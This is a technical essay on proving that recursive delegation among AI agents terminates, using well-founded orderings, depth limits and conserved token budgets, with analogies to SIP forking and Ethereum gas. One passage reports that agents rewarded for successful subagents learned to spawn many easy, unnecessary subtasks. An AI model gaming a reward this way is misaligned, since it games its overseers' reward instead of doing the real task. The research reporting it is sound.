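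For numbers, there is an easy way to compare two multisets. Write each in descending order and compare the lists as in a dictionary, with a list that runs out first counting as smaller. In the reference-checking game the lists are

$$(3) > (2,2) > (2,1,1,1) > (2,1,1) > (1,1,1,1) > \dots$$

These lists vary in length, and dictionary order on lists of varying length can allow an endless descent, such as (1), (0, 1), (0, 0, 1) and so on. That descent can't occur here because each list must be in descending order, and (0, 1) is not.

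Dershowitz and Manna prove that this ordering of finite multisets is well-founded exactly when the ordering of their elements is. Their proof also uses König's lemma. They assume an endless descent of multisets and build a tree in which each new element is a child of the larger element it replaced. A step that only removes elements would add no nodes, so they introduce an extra element, smaller than all the others, and put a copy of it below each removed element. Every step then adds at least one node, so an endless descent produces an infinite tree, which by the lemma has an infinite path. The elements along this path decrease forever, which contradicts the assumption that their ordering is well-founded.

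One of their examples is a program that clears a railway yard. It repeatedly selects a train, removes it if it has only one car, and otherwise splits it into two shorter trains. Twice the number of cars minus the number of trains falls by exactly one at each step, so a yard with one five-car train is empty after nine steps. This argument depends on splitting a train leaving the number of cars unchanged. The multiset of train lengths also falls at each step, and that argument would still work if the program could replace a train with any finite number of shorter trains, but it doesn't give the number of steps.

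Agents seldom split a task into parts that add up exactly to the original. Their subtasks can overlap or include extra work, such as checking one another's results, so the multiset argument often fits better.

The same ordering can cover the agents' own runs. In the ball game an agent hands out all its subtasks at once, but a real agent can start one subagent, read its answer and then start others. To allow for this, give each agent a pair $(r, c)$, where $r$ is its rank and $c$ is the number of calls it may still make. A call by an agent at (2, 20) that starts three subagents replaces that pair with

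$$(2,19),\ (1,20),\ (1,20),\ (1,20).$$

All four pairs are lower than (2, 20) in lexicographic order, so the multiset decreases. It also decreases when a call starts no subagent and when an agent finishes and leaves the collection. If agents work in parallel, one can list their calls in the order they occur.

The multiset therefore decreases with every call, so the system can make only finitely many calls. This argument replaces the two conditions in König's lemma with a single decreasing quantity. If no call starts more than three subagents and ranks go no lower than 0, the root agent can have at most 60 children and each of these at most 60 of its own, so the tree contains at most $1 + 60 + 3600 = 3661$ agents.

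### The hydra game

A proof that a process ends can give very little information about when. In *Proving termination with multiset orderings*, Paulson (2022) applies the ordering to a set of rules for calculating Ackermann's function, which takes two whole numbers and produces a third. The calculation always finishes, but for the inputs 4 and 2 the result already has 19,729 digits.

The hydra game in Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris's *Accessible Independence Results for Peano Arithmetic* (1982) is far more extreme. The hydra is a finite tree whose heads are the nodes at the ends of its branches. At each stage, Hercules chops off one head. If the head grew directly from the root, nothing replaces it. Otherwise, at stage $n$, the hydra grows $n$ new copies of the node that held the head, along with everything still above that node. The copies are attached to the next node down toward the root.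 Hercules wins if only the root is left.

Take a hydra that consists of three segments in a line, with a single head at the top:

1. Hercules chops off the head. The hydra grows one copy of the node just below it, so it now has two heads side by side, each two segments from the root.
2. He chops off one of these. The hydra grows two copies of what is left of that branch, so three branches now rise from the root, each two segments long.
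3. He chops the head off one branch. The shortened branch and its three new copies are four heads attached directly to the root, and two long branches remain.

If Hercules shortens the remaining long branches first, at stages 4 and 5, he has 15 heads left to remove from the root and wins after 20 stages. If he always works on the smallest branch first, he delays the cuts that produce new growth until the stage number is higher, and needs 37 stages. With four segments in a line instead of three, this slower strategy takes more stages than there are atoms in the observable universe.

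Yet Hercules slays every such hydra, no matter which heads he chooses, as *Star Games and Hydras* (2020) and several other works prove. The multiset ordering explains why. A hydra can be treated as the multiset of the branches that rise from its root, and each branch as the multiset of the smaller branches that rise from it, up to the heads. When Hercules chops off a head, finitely many copies of a smaller branch replace one branch. This makes the multiset that contained the original branch smaller, and so too every multiset that contains that one, down to the root. The whole hydra is therefore smaller in this ordering after each stage, however many heads it has gained.

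A falling rank alone therefore doesn't protect whoever pays for a delegation tree's run. Ranks of $\omega$ or higher can guarantee only that the work will end, and it may go far over budget before it does.

The proof that Hercules wins also needs more than Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the natural numbers that covers addition, multiplication and proof by induction. *Hydra Battles and AC Termination* (2023) quotes Kirby and Paris's theorem that these axioms cannot prove that "every recursive strategy is a winning strategy", where a recursive strategy is one that a program can carry out.

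The reason is how large the ranks become. In the ball game, we can replace each ball numbered $n$ with the ordinal $\omega^n$ and add the results, so the balls 2, 1 and 1 become $\omega^2 + \omega \cdot 2$. All these ordinals are below $\omega^\omega$. Hydras have multisets inside multisets, so their ranks reach $\omega^\omega$, $\omega^{\omega^\omega}$ and so on. The smallest ordinal above all of these is called $\varepsilon_0$.

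*Mathematical Incompleteness Results in First-Order Peano Arithmetic* (2021) recounts Gerhard Gentzen's proof that a contradiction in Peano arithmetic would yield an endless, computable descent of ordinals below $\varepsilon_0$. Ruling out every such descent would therefore prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. The paper suggests that the same obstacle applies to Hercules's strategies in the hydra game, because such a descent can be translated into the game.

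This obstacle does not arise for the ball game. Harris (2010), in *Hydra games?*, a message to a mailing list for logicians, presents the game as a relative of the hydra game that needs only a smaller ordinal, and Peano arithmetic can carry out induction up to $\omega^\omega$. The obstacle also does not arise for delegation in which each task has a natural number as its rank.

*Hydra games for recursively Mahlo operations* (2018) explains that Peano arithmetic can prove, for each particular hydra, that it eventually dies, but cannot prove the single statement that every hydra does. A given hydra has a fixed height, which keeps its ranks below a fixed ordinal smaller than $\varepsilon_0$, and Peano arithmetic can rule out endless descents from that ordinal. An engineer who wants to prove that one particular agent system stops is therefore unlikely to need stronger axioms, even if the system's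 tasks multiply as a hydra's heads do.

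## Whether giving each subagent a smaller task is enough

Making each subagent's task smaller than its parent's may guarantee that delegation ends, depending on what "smaller" means and who checks it. Task size is an obvious candidate for a ranking function because it seems that a task can't shrink forever.

Ehrlich and Blackman rely on this argument in Lossless Context Management (LCM), a memory system they built into a coding agent called Volt. They claim that Volt needs no depth limit because a rule about the scope of delegated work gives a "structural" guarantee of termination.

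### The scope-reduction rule

A Volt subagent that delegates must declare which work it hands over and which it keeps. If it can't name any work it is keeping, the harness rejects the call and instructs the subagent to do the work itself. Ehrlich and Blackman conclude that responsibility strictly shrinks at each delegation, so every chain ends with an agent that does the work.

The rule has three exemptions:

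- The root agent may hand over its whole task. This is harmless, because it adds at most one level to a chain.
- Agents that only read and explore files are exempt. This is harmless too, because they can't start subagents.
- An agent that starts several subagents in parallel doesn't have to declare what it keeps. This exemption allows endless chains.

Ehrlich and Blackman's evaluation, which showed no runaway delegation, is weak evidence that the rule works. They tested Volt on OOLONG, a benchmark in which a model must classify nearly every entry in a long text and combine the results. Volt handled the long texts mainly by having the harness send each entry to a separate model call without tools. Those calls can't delegate, so the evaluation did little to test the rule. Ehrlich and Blackman don't report how often the harness rejected a delegation.

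Volt also has a tool that starts a full subagent for each item in a list, and those subagents can use the same tool. For example, one agent can start a subagent per repository, and each of these can start one per file. Ehrlich and Blackman saw no infinite recursion here either, which they say is "likely" because each level works on a smaller unit. That explanation is sound for repositories and files but doesn't hold for every task.

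### When shrinking tasks do guarantee an end

Suppose a task is a set of $n$ items that no agent may divide, such as files, and each subagent receives some but not all of its parent's items. Every chain of delegation then ends, as it does when each subagent receives only some of its parent's tools. Since every agent needs at least one item, no agent can be deeper than $n - 1$.

Some agent tasks have this form. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) divides a task of $s$ steps into subtasks of $m$ steps each. It sets $m = 1$, and a one-step subtask cannot be divided further.

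Giving each subagent a smaller task limits the depth of the delegation tree much better than its size. With ten files, there can be at most 19 agents if no two subagents of the same parent share a file. But if subagents may share files, an agent with $n$ files could start $n$ subagents, each with a different file left out. If every agent with more than one file did this, ten files would produce 6,235,301 agents, although no chain of delegation would contain more than ten agents.

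Small subtasks can also multiply in practice. In one experiment in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, training rewarded agents for how many of their subagents succeeded. The agents learned to start many subagents on easy, unnecessary subtasks, and their success rate on the actual tasks eventually dropped sharply. Rewarding the proportion of subagents that succeeded avoided this.

### Tasks that can always be divided again

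An item that looks indivisible may still be split. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* gives the example of a document with 1,772 labelled entries, where the root agent starts one subagent per entry. A subagent that finds its entry complex can then write a script that starts more subagents to work on it. The number of entries therefore doesn't limit the depth of delegation, so the system needs its separate depth limit.

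An open-ended question may have no smallest parts. An agent investigating why a company's sales fell could divide the question by region, its subagents could divide it by product, and their own subagents could divide it by type of customer. Each question is narrower than the one before, but agents can always find another way to divide it.

*ReCAP* (2025), a planning method for agents, keeps dividing a task until it reaches a "primitive" subtask, which the agent can carry out as a single action. This stopping rule doesn't guarantee that the agent will ever reach one. The model also revises the list of remaining subtasks after completing each one, so it could keep adding subtasks as fast as it completes them.

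*Micro-Act* (2025), a method for resolving conflicts between a model's own knowledge and the documents it retrieves, offers an argument that division must stop. It concerns successive turns of one process, but the reasoning would apply equally to a chain of subagents. Let $C_t$ be the complexity of the material after $t$ turns, and suppose the model divides the material only while $C_t$ is above a threshold $\tau$. *Micro-Act* assumes that

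$$C_{t+1} < C_t$$

at every turn, and concludes that the complexity reaches the threshold after finitely many turns.

This doesn't follow, because the complexity can fall at every turn without ever reaching the threshold. With a threshold of 1, for example, it could be 2, 1.5, 1.25 and so on. The conclusion would hold if every turn lowered the complexity by at least some fixed amount $\delta > 0$, because there would then be at most $(C_0 - \tau)/\delta$ turns, rounded up. *Micro-Act* also sets a maximum number of turns, which guarantees that the process stops.

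### When the model judges what is smaller

Volt's subagents describe in words the work they hand over and the work they keep. Ehrlich and Blackman don't mention the harness computing a task size from these descriptions, so the guarantee of termination depends on the model's own description of its work.

Suppose a subagent has to summarise a report. It delegates "summarise the report" and declares that it will keep "check the result". Its subagent does the same, and so does every subagent after that. Each agent keeps some work, but it still passes on the whole task it received, because the checking was not part of that task.

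Ehrlich and Blackman could reply that the harness should reject such a call because the agent is handing over its entire task, which the rule is clearly meant to prevent. But recognising these cases requires judging what two pieces of text mean, and one wrong judgement at each level is enough to keep the chain going forever.

Models sometimes check far more than they need to. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) describes a run in which the model DeepSeek v3.2 kept making new calls to verify answers it had already found. It spent more than 12 minutes on a question about which of two labels was more common. The run did end, and it is only one example.

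A chain can also return to its starting point even if every agent honestly believes it is delegating something smaller:

1. An agent has to fix a failing login test. It keeps the job of writing up the change, and delegates finding out why the test fails.
2. The second agent keeps the job of reading the error log, and delegates getting the test environment to start.
3. The third agent finds that the environment won't start until the login test passes. It keeps the job of restarting the environment, and delegates fixing the login test.

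The fourth agent has the same task as the first. Each delegation seemed to make the task smaller, but no agent compared its subagent's task with the tasks further up the chain. A value that keeps decreasing in a well-founded ordering can never return to where it started, so these judgements of "smaller" don't form a well-founded ordering.

The rule can also reject delegation that makes progress. Suppose an agent completes part of its task and hands all the rest to a successor. The successor's task is smaller, but the first agent keeps none of the remaining work, so the rule as stated forbids the call. Such chains can be useful. *Harness as a Language* (2026) reports a run with 69 successive handovers like this, in which the last agent searched its inherited history and answered an exam question correctly.

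To show that a chain ends, the harness therefore has to compare the task each agent received with the task it passes on, rather than check what the agent keeps.

### Chains made by parallel splitting

When an agent splits a task among parallel subagents, the subagents are all one level below it. If one of them splits its own task, the chain gains another level, and this can happen repeatedly.

An agent that has to translate a manual could start two subagents in parallel, one to translate the manual and one to list its technical terms. The subagent translating the manual could do the same, and so on endlessly, without any agent having to declare what it is keeping. The exemption would be safe if subagents started in parallel couldn't delegate, or if the harness checked that each had a smaller task than its parent.

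### A fixed depth limit instead

A depth limit avoids the need to compare tasks. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a system that uses one to read texts too long for a model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. The harness stores the text as a variable in a programming environment. The model writes code that inspects the text, cuts it into pieces and calls a model on those pieces. With a maximum depth of 1, these are plain model calls that can't delegate, while higher limits let them make further calls.

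The limit rules out endless chains, but each agent still runs until its model sets a final answer. Zhang and colleagues note that if each turn adds at most $c$ tokens to a context window of $K$ tokens, an agent can take at most $K/c$ turns. The agent can still make any number of sub-calls in each turn, and they list "exploding sub-call costs" as an unsolved problem.

They tested maximum depths from 0, which allows no further model calls, to 3. The scores below are for OOLONG and for OOLONG-Pairs, a harder version in which the answer depends on pairs of entries:

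| Model and test | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, OOLONG | 36.0 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5, OOLONG-Pairs | 43.9 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG | 43.5 | 48.0 | 26.0 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG-Pairs | 17.3 | 23.1 | 19.0 | 21.1 |

GPT-5 gained from greater depth, especially on the harder test. Qwen3-Coder often wrote code with syntax errors, and Zhang and colleagues explain that deeper recursion spread these errors to the calls below. Its score still rose from 44.7 at depth 1 to 68.0 at depth 2 on a test of questions about 1,000 documents. OOLONG-Pairs has only 20 questions, so small differences there mean little.

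Wang repeated part of this work with two other models. On OOLONG, raising the recursion depth from 1 to 2 lowered DeepSeek v3.2's score from 42.1 to 33.7 and Kimi K2's from 60.0 to 55.0. On a simple search for one phrase in a long text, DeepSeek v3.2 took 3.6 seconds without recursion, 89.3 seconds at depth 1 and 344.5 seconds at depth 2, and its accuracy fell with each increase in depth. Wang ran each condition once, on 20 questions.

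These models had no special training in recursion. *Recursive Agent Optimization* trained a small model to delegate and found that it used greater depth on harder tasks. In one test, agents had to craft items from ingredients that they might first have to craft. The hardest items required seven to nine levels of crafting. The delegating agent, trained with a depth limit of 6 but tested with a limit of 12, made 88% of these, compared with 20% for an agent trained to work alone. On a test of web research, the delegating agent reached the maximum depth of 4 on the questions that only it could answer, so the limit may have prevented it from answering others.

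Fixing the depth also limits what recursion can solve in principle. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) proves that if the maximum depth does not grow with the problem, recursion can solve no more problems than a single agent that manages its own context well, for example by summarising it. The proof does not show how well current models perform, but it suggests that a depth limit should grow with the size of the task, which requires a way to measure that size.

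### A size that the harness computes

LCM already includes such a measurement for a different purpose. When a model summarises old messages, the harness counts the tokens in the summary instead of relying on the model to report whether it is shorter. If the summary isn't shorter than the original, the harness prompts for a more drastic one. If that isn't shorter either, a program cuts the text to 512 tokens without using a model.

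Roy, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *The Y-Combinator for LLMs*, apply the same principle to recursion. In their system, λ-RLM, a program cuts the text into $k$ pieces, cuts those into $k$ pieces each, and continues until every piece is at most $\tau$ tokens long. Only then does a model read the pieces. A piece of length $L$ greater than $\tau$ has the rank

$$r = \left\lceil \log_k \frac{L}{\tau} \right\rceil,$$

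where the brackets mean rounding up, and pieces of length $\tau$ or less have rank 0. Every cut lowers the rank by at least 1, and a piece of rank 0 goes to a model call that can't delegate. The process therefore ends if every model call and every operation of the program does.

For a text of 128,000 tokens, with $k = 2$ and $\tau = 8{,}000$, the root has rank 4. Four rounds of cutting produce 16 pieces, so the system makes one model call to identify the type of task and then 16 to read the pieces. This count assumes that the system discards no pieces and that a program combines the answers.

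Even with this guarantee, λ-RLM was more accurate than ordinary recursive language models in 29 of 36 comparisons, and it was up to 4.1 times faster. However, the model has to choose from a short list of task types, such as searching or summarising, each with a fixed plan for dividing the work, so it can't devise a plan of its own.

Length is not always the right measure of a task's size. In the chain of 69 handovers, each agent received the full history of all earlier agents, so the text grew with each handover. The number of unanswered questions would be a valid rank there if each agent had to answer at least one before handing over.

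The harness can also allow the model to choose how to divide a task, as long as it checks the result. Suppose a subagent has 40 files to review. To delegate, it must list the files each new subagent will receive, and the harness rejects the call if any list contains all 40 or any file outside the 40. This solves the problems with Volt's rule:

- An agent that keeps only the checking can't delegate, because it would pass on all 40 files.
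- A parallel call can't contain the whole task, because the harness checks every list separately.
- An agent that has reviewed five files can hand over the other 35, even though it keeps nothing for itself.
- A chain can't return to an earlier task, because no agent can get back a file that an agent above it left out.

The harness must also restrict each subagent to the files on its list. Otherwise, the list could shrink while the work stayed the same.

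This check would also prevent an agent from asking a subagent for a second opinion on all 40 files. To allow that, the harness could use a rank made of two numbers, the number of files followed by the number of second opinions still allowed in the chain. Each request for a second opinion would lower the latter number, so the rank would still fall.

A question like why sales fell has no such count, because nobody can list its parts in advance. For such tasks, the harness has to measure something other than the task, such as how many tokens each agent may use.

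## Budgets divided among subagents

Even if nobody can measure the size of a task, a harness can count the tokens that agents use on it. It can give the root agent a token budget and let each agent pass part of its own budget to its subagents. If agents divide the budget instead of copying it, and each agent uses at least a fixed minimum number of tokens, then the budget limits the number of agents in the whole delegation tree, however they split up the task.

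### The conservation rule

A harness conserves a budget if it ensures that an agent's own spending, plus the budgets the agent gives its children, never exceeds the agent's own budget. Let $B_a$ be the budget of agent $a$, and $s_a$ the amount it has spent itself. The rule is

$$s_a + \sum_b B_b \le B_a,$$

where the sum covers the children that $a$ has started so far. For example, a root agent with 100,000 tokens might spend 10,000 on reading the sales figures and give two subagents 40,000 each. It then has 10,000 left for itself or for a third subagent.

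Under this rule, an agent and all its descendants together never spend more than that agent's budget. The proof works upwards from the agents that have no children:

1. An agent without children has spent $s_a$, which the rule keeps at or below $B_a$.
2. Suppose the claim holds for each of an agent's children. The agent and its descendants have then spent at most $s_a$ plus the sum of the children's budgets, and by the rule this is at most $B_a$.
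3. At any moment the harness has started only finitely many agents, so repeating step 2 eventually reaches the root. The whole tree has therefore spent at most the root's budget $B$.

The proof applies at every moment of the run and doesn't assume that the tree stays finite, so even a system that kept starting agents forever would never spend more than $B$.

### A minimum cost for every agent

Conservation limits total spending but not the number of agents. The rule allows an agent to spend nothing and pass its whole task and its whole budget $B$ to a child. The child can do the same, so the chain of delegation can continue forever.

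A real agent uses tokens as soon as its model reads its instructions, so a token budget rules out this chain if the harness counts those tokens. A budget that limits only web searches doesn't rule it out, because an agent can delegate without searching.

Suppose that the harness charges every agent at least $c$ when it starts, and refuses to start an agent whose budget is smaller than $c$. If there are $N$ agents, they have spent at least $Nc$ between them. Since the whole tree spends at most $B$,

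$$N \le \frac{B}{c}.$$

With a budget of 100,000 tokens and a minimum of 2,000 per agent, there can be at most 50 agents. They could form a single chain, or one root agent with 49 children. A depth limit alone doesn't bound the number of agents, because it doesn't limit branching.

Halving the budget at each delegation makes the tree much shallower than a chain. Five halvings of 100,000 leave 3,125 tokens, and a sixth would leave less than 2,000, so there can be at most five levels below the root. The agents' own costs reduce this to four. In the table below, each agent pays its 2,000 tokens and then gives everything it has left to two children:

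| Depth | Agents | Budget of each | Left after paying 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100,000 | 98,000 |
| 1 | 2 | 49,000 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 4 | 23,500 | 21,500 |
| 3 | 8 | 10,750 | 8,750 |
| 4 | 16 | 4,375 | 2,375 |

Each of the 16 agents at the bottom has enough budget to start one subagent, but not two. If they all did, there would be 47 agents in total.

If budgets are conserved and creating each subagent uses at least $c$ of its parent's budget, the delegation tree meets both conditions of König's lemma. An agent can create only finitely many children, and each child's budget is at least $c$ smaller than its parent's, so the number of whole multiples of $c$ in a budget is a natural-number rank that falls from parent to child. If every model call and tool call also uses some minimum amount of the budget, the number of calls in the whole tree is limited too, and no agent can run forever.

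### Conservation proofs for agent systems

*Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (Talluri, Anne and colleagues, 2026) proves a budget conservation theorem for agents that write software. Each agent has separate budgets for iterations, tool calls, tokens, seconds, retries and handoffs to other agents, and conservation has to hold for each one. Retries draw on the same parent budget as first attempts, so repeating a failed task can't exceed that budget.

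The proof by Talluri and colleagues shows why the rule must count the tokens an agent uses itself. They first try a weaker rule, which only requires the children's budgets to fit within the parent's. An agent could then use 100,000 tokens itself and still give its child 100,000. The child could do the same, so the total would have no limit. They notice this gap and complete the proof with the full rule.

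An illustration in the paper still states the theorem with the weaker rule. In its example, an orchestrating agent with 30 iterations and 100 tool calls divides all of them among a researcher, a coder and a tester. Under the full rule, the orchestrator could not then run any iterations of its own.

The theorem concerns budget use and assumes that every agent's run is finite. Talluri and colleagues infer this from a limit on how deep each search of the code index can go, but an agent can always start another search. Their system's iteration budget is a better reason to expect termination, because each pass through an agent's loop, including the first, uses one iteration. Every agent that calls a model therefore uses at least one iteration, so with 30 iterations at the root, no more than 30 agents can call a model.

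The theorem also assumes that each tool call has a fixed cost. If costs vary, as they do when a model's output varies in length, Talluri and colleagues weaken the result to a bound on expected spending. They also sketch a limit on the probability of a large overrun. A harness can keep the hard bound by capping the length of each output and reserving the cost of a maximum-length output before each call.

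They check the rule before any agent runs, in a single pass over a graph of the planned agents. They contrast this with *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026), which attaches a seven-part contract to each agent and proves conservation during the run. They argue that a check during the run comes too late because it detects an overrun only after the new agent has made its first call.

Checking budgets before the run works for a fixed plan but can't cover recursive delegation, because nobody knows the tree of subagents until the models have chosen their subtasks. During the run, the harness can compare each requested budget with what the parent has left and refuse any request that exceeds it before the subagent starts.

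Fang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents*, set hard limits on tool calls and output tokens for an agent that answers questions by searching. The agent does not delegate, but its several lines of search draw on the same two budgets. At each step, a program uses estimated costs to choose whether the model will search, look for a missing intermediate fact or answer. The harness deducts the actual cost after the step.

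The argument that each step uses a minimum amount of the budget applies here too. A search of either kind must make exactly one tool call, so an agent with 20 tool calls can search at most 20 times. An answer uses no tool call, but it contains at least one token, so the token budget limits the number of answers. Both limits hold even if the estimates are badly wrong.

### A counter that each call copies

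Liu's bound of $n$ passes for a loop capped at $n$ assumes that the loop's body calls the loop at most once per pass. The bound therefore holds for every program in λ_A only if the language's type system, the rules that determine which programs are valid, enforces this assumption.

It doesn't. The rule for loops requires only that the body take a function from some type to itself and return another function of that kind. The following body meets this requirement:

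$$\lambda s.\,\lambda x.\; s\,(s\,x)$$

Here $s$ is the loop with its counter lowered by one, and $x$ is the input. If $s$ takes a text and returns a text, then $s\,x$ and $s\,(s\,x)$ are both texts, so the body's types are correct even though it calls the loop twice.

Both calls receive the same counter, $n - 1$. If $U(n)$ is the number of passes, then $U(0) = 0$ and

$$U(n) = 1 + 2\,U(n-1),$$

which gives 1, 3, 7, 15 and in general $2^n - 1$. With a cap of 20, one model call per pass and a price of one cent per call, the run costs 10,485.75 dollars instead of 20 cents.

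The example refutes the bound of $n$ passes, but not Liu's proof that such loops end. The bound is still correct for the ordinary agent loops that Liu translates from configuration files, because each branch of those loops either calls the loop once or returns.

Even for these loops, the theorem's bound on cost may be too low. It multiplies the cap by the price of the most expensive single call, but a pass normally includes both a model call and a tool call. Liu's tests count both, which gives a limit of 40 calls for a research agent capped at 20 passes. The agent made 15.

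One repair would be a type system that lets the body use $s$ at most once. This would restore the bound, but it would also forbid any agent from splitting its task between two copies of itself. A better repair for delegation is to divide the counter. If the two calls receive $n_1$ and $n_2$, with $n_1 + n_2 = n - 1$, and neither uses more passes than it receives, the total is at most

$$1 + n_1 + n_2 = n.$$

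This is a conserved budget in which each pass uses 1 unit. A depth limit behaves like Liu's counter, because every child receives the full remaining depth no matter how many siblings it has.

### Lending fuel in L3M

In *L3M*, Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026) describe a harness that divides budgets while agents run. They wrote it in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs, so some of their theorems are about the code that actually runs.

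L3M measures budgets in fuel, and one unit allows one model call. A person sets the root agent's fuel, and each parent lends fuel to the children it starts. The harness records each agent's fuel where the agent can't write to it, and rejects any loan larger than the parent's remaining fuel.

The theorem about fuel concerns one batch of loans. Suppose a parent has a limit of $L$ and lends amounts $L_1, \dots, L_k$ to new children, after which it has $A$ left. Lean has verified that

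$$L_1 + \dots + L_k + A \le L.$$

A parent with a limit of 100 calls that has already made 10 could lend 40 to one child and 30 to another. It would have 20 left, and the three agents' remaining calls would total 90, which is within the limit.

Eisenach and colleagues list the property as a bound on everything a subtree of agents can spend, but they state that it covers only one batch. A bound for a whole run needs a further proof about later loans, returns and updates. Returns need particular care because when the harness removes a finished child, it gives the child's loan back to the parent and rebuilds the parent's account from the remaining children. The missing proof would have to show that calls made by removed children still count against the parent, since otherwise a parent could lend the same fuel repeatedly.

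If the whole-run bound holds, at most 100 agents can call a model with 100 units of fuel. But an agent that never calls its model uses no fuel, so limiting the total number of agents requires a separate deduction for starting each one, or a minimum loan.

A person can also run L3M without a fuel limit, and Eisenach and colleagues note that only the provider's bill then limits the session.

### Call forking in internet telephony

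Internet telephony had the same problem with a copied limit. The Session Initiation Protocol (SIP) sets up calls through servers called proxies. A proxy can fork a request, sending copies to several addresses so that a person's desk phone and mobile ring together.

Each request carries a hop limit, normally 70 at the start, which every proxy lowers by one. This stops a request from being forwarded forever, but when a proxy forwards a request to several addresses, each copy keeps the full remaining limit. An attacker could register two addresses and set each to forward requests to both, so that one request would become two, then four, then eight. After 70 hops there could be $2^{70}$ copies, or about $10^{21}$.

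RFC 5393 (2008), an Internet Engineering Task Force standard, addresses this by requiring a proxy to check for loops before it forks a request. It also adds a second number, Max-Breadth, with a recommended starting value of 60. A proxy must divide this number among the copies it sends at the same time, and every copy needs at least 1. A proxy that receives a request with a breadth of 60 could send two copies with 30 each, but not 60 each.

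Max-Breadth has the two features a budget needs, division and a minimum share. But a proxy gets back the share it gave to a copy when that copy's branch of the call ends. Max-Breadth therefore limits how many branches exist at once, and a proxy with a breadth of 1 can still try two addresses one after the other. A token budget is stronger in this respect because an agent can't get back the tokens it has spent.

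### Gas in Ethereum

The blockchain Ethereum runs programs that can call one another, and meters their execution in units called gas. Whoever starts a program sets the amount of gas. Every instruction that lets the program continue uses at least a minimum amount, and a program that calls another passes on part of what it has left. Only unused gas goes back to the caller. Because calls cannot add to the total and continuing always uses some of it, every run ends, even though Ethereum programs can contain loops.

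Ethereum also had a depth limit of 1,024 calls. An attacker's program could exploit it by calling itself 1,023 times and then calling someone else's program, whose own calls would fail because the limit had been reached.

EIP-150, a change to Ethereum's rules in 2016, made gas the effective limit on depth instead. It increased the gas used by a call from 40 to 700 units and required the caller to keep at least one sixty-fourth of its remaining gas. Under these rules, a program that starts with 10 million units can nest at most about 340 calls, so it runs out of gas long before it reaches the old depth limit.

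The fixed amount of gas deducted for each call guarantees that the calls eventually end, because passing on a fixed fraction alone could in principle continue forever. The caller keeps a fraction so that it can still deal with the failure if the program it called uses up all its gas.

### When the budget runs out

An agent stops when its budget runs out, whether or not it has finished. In the halving example, each parent passes everything beyond its first 2,000 tokens to its children, so it has none left to read their answers. A useful minimum token allowance must cover this reading too, or the harness must reserve tokens for it, as Ethereum does with gas.

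When too little of the budget remains for another useful search, Fang and colleagues' program prompts the model to answer at once from the evidence it already has. It also penalizes searching more heavily as the budget shrinks. In their tests on questions that require several linked facts, this penalty accounted for most of the improvement over other methods. An answer given under these conditions can still be wrong because it is based on incomplete evidence.

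Delegation makes budgeting harder because a parent has to divide its budget before it knows which subtask is hard. Suppose a root agent with 100,000 tokens spends 4,000 itself and gives eight subagents 12,000 each. Seven need only 5,000 each, but the eighth needs 30,000. The eighth stops before finishing, although the others have 49,000 unused tokens between them.

The harness can return those unspent tokens to the root, which can then give the hard subtask a larger budget. The total still stays within the bound because, once a child and its descendants have finished, the harness can replace the child's budget in the conservation rule with the amount they spent.

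The root's budget is also hard to choose. Eisenach and colleagues tested L3M on 37 computing tasks, and successful attempts took an average of 53 model calls. When a second model reviewed the agent's shell commands, the average rose to between 101 and 107 calls, while the success rate stayed about the same. A limit of 60 calls based on the first figure would cut off many of the reviewed attempts if the reviewer's calls counted towards it.

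Stopping early can also leave work half done. When an Ethereum program runs out of gas, the system undoes the program's changes. L3M can restore files an agent edited with its file tools, but it can't take back a web request or code the agent has already sent to another server.

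## Unbounded branching and the limits of current agent systems

A conserved token budget limits both the depth of a delegation tree and the number of children each agent can start. Several current agent products use simpler limits, usually on depth and on how many subagents run at the same time. Neither limits the total number of children an agent can start over its whole run, so a tree of limited depth can still become infinite if one agent keeps starting children.

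### Bounded, finite and infinite branching

Branching can be limited to different degrees:

- It is bounded if some number, fixed before the run, is at least as large as the number of children any agent can have. A harness that refuses every agent's eleventh request for a subagent bounds branching at 10.
- It is finite but unbounded if every agent starts finitely many children, but no number fixed before the run is sure to be large enough. The agent that starts one subagent per file in a shared folder branches in this way.
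- It is infinite if some agent goes on starting children forever.

Suppose a harness also limits depth to 3. If each agent can spawn at most 10 subagents, anyone can calculate the tree's maximum size in advance. If each agent spawns a finite number of subagents but that number has no fixed limit, the tree is still finite, but nobody can calculate its maximum size in advance. If an agent spawns infinitely many subagents, the tree is infinite.

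With a fixed depth limit, the second result doesn't require König's lemma, because the tree has only four levels and each contains finitely many agents.

### An infinite tree without an endless chain

Suppose someone asks an agent to test a sorting program on lists of every length, and the agent takes the request literally. It starts one chain of subagents for a list of length 1, another for a list of length 2, and so on. In each chain, a subagent checks one position in the sorted list and hands the remaining positions to the next subagent. The tree looks like this, with each subagent labelled by the number of positions it receives:

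```
root
├── 1
├── 2 ── 1
├── 3 ── 2 ── 1
├── 4 ── 3 ── 2 ── 1
└── ...
```

Every chain in this tree ends, because the chain for a list of length $n$ contains $n$ subagents. The tree is infinite all the same. Once the first $k$ chains are complete, it contains

$$1 + \frac{k(k+1)}{2}$$

agents, which is 5,051 for $k = 100$, and the root then starts the next chain. König's lemma does not apply, because the root has infinitely many children.

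The tree has a ranking function that assigns each subagent the number of positions it receives, which falls by one at every delegation. The root's rank must be greater than all of these numbers, so it can't be a natural number, and the smallest ordinal that works is $\omega$.

A ranking function therefore proves that every chain ends, but not that the tree is finite. In Smullyan's ball game, the root would correspond to a ball that the player replaces with infinitely many lower-numbered balls, which the rules forbid.

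A depth limit doesn't help here either. With a limit of 3, the harness would cut the longer chains down to three subagents, but the root would still start infinitely many chains.

### Starting every chain or choosing one

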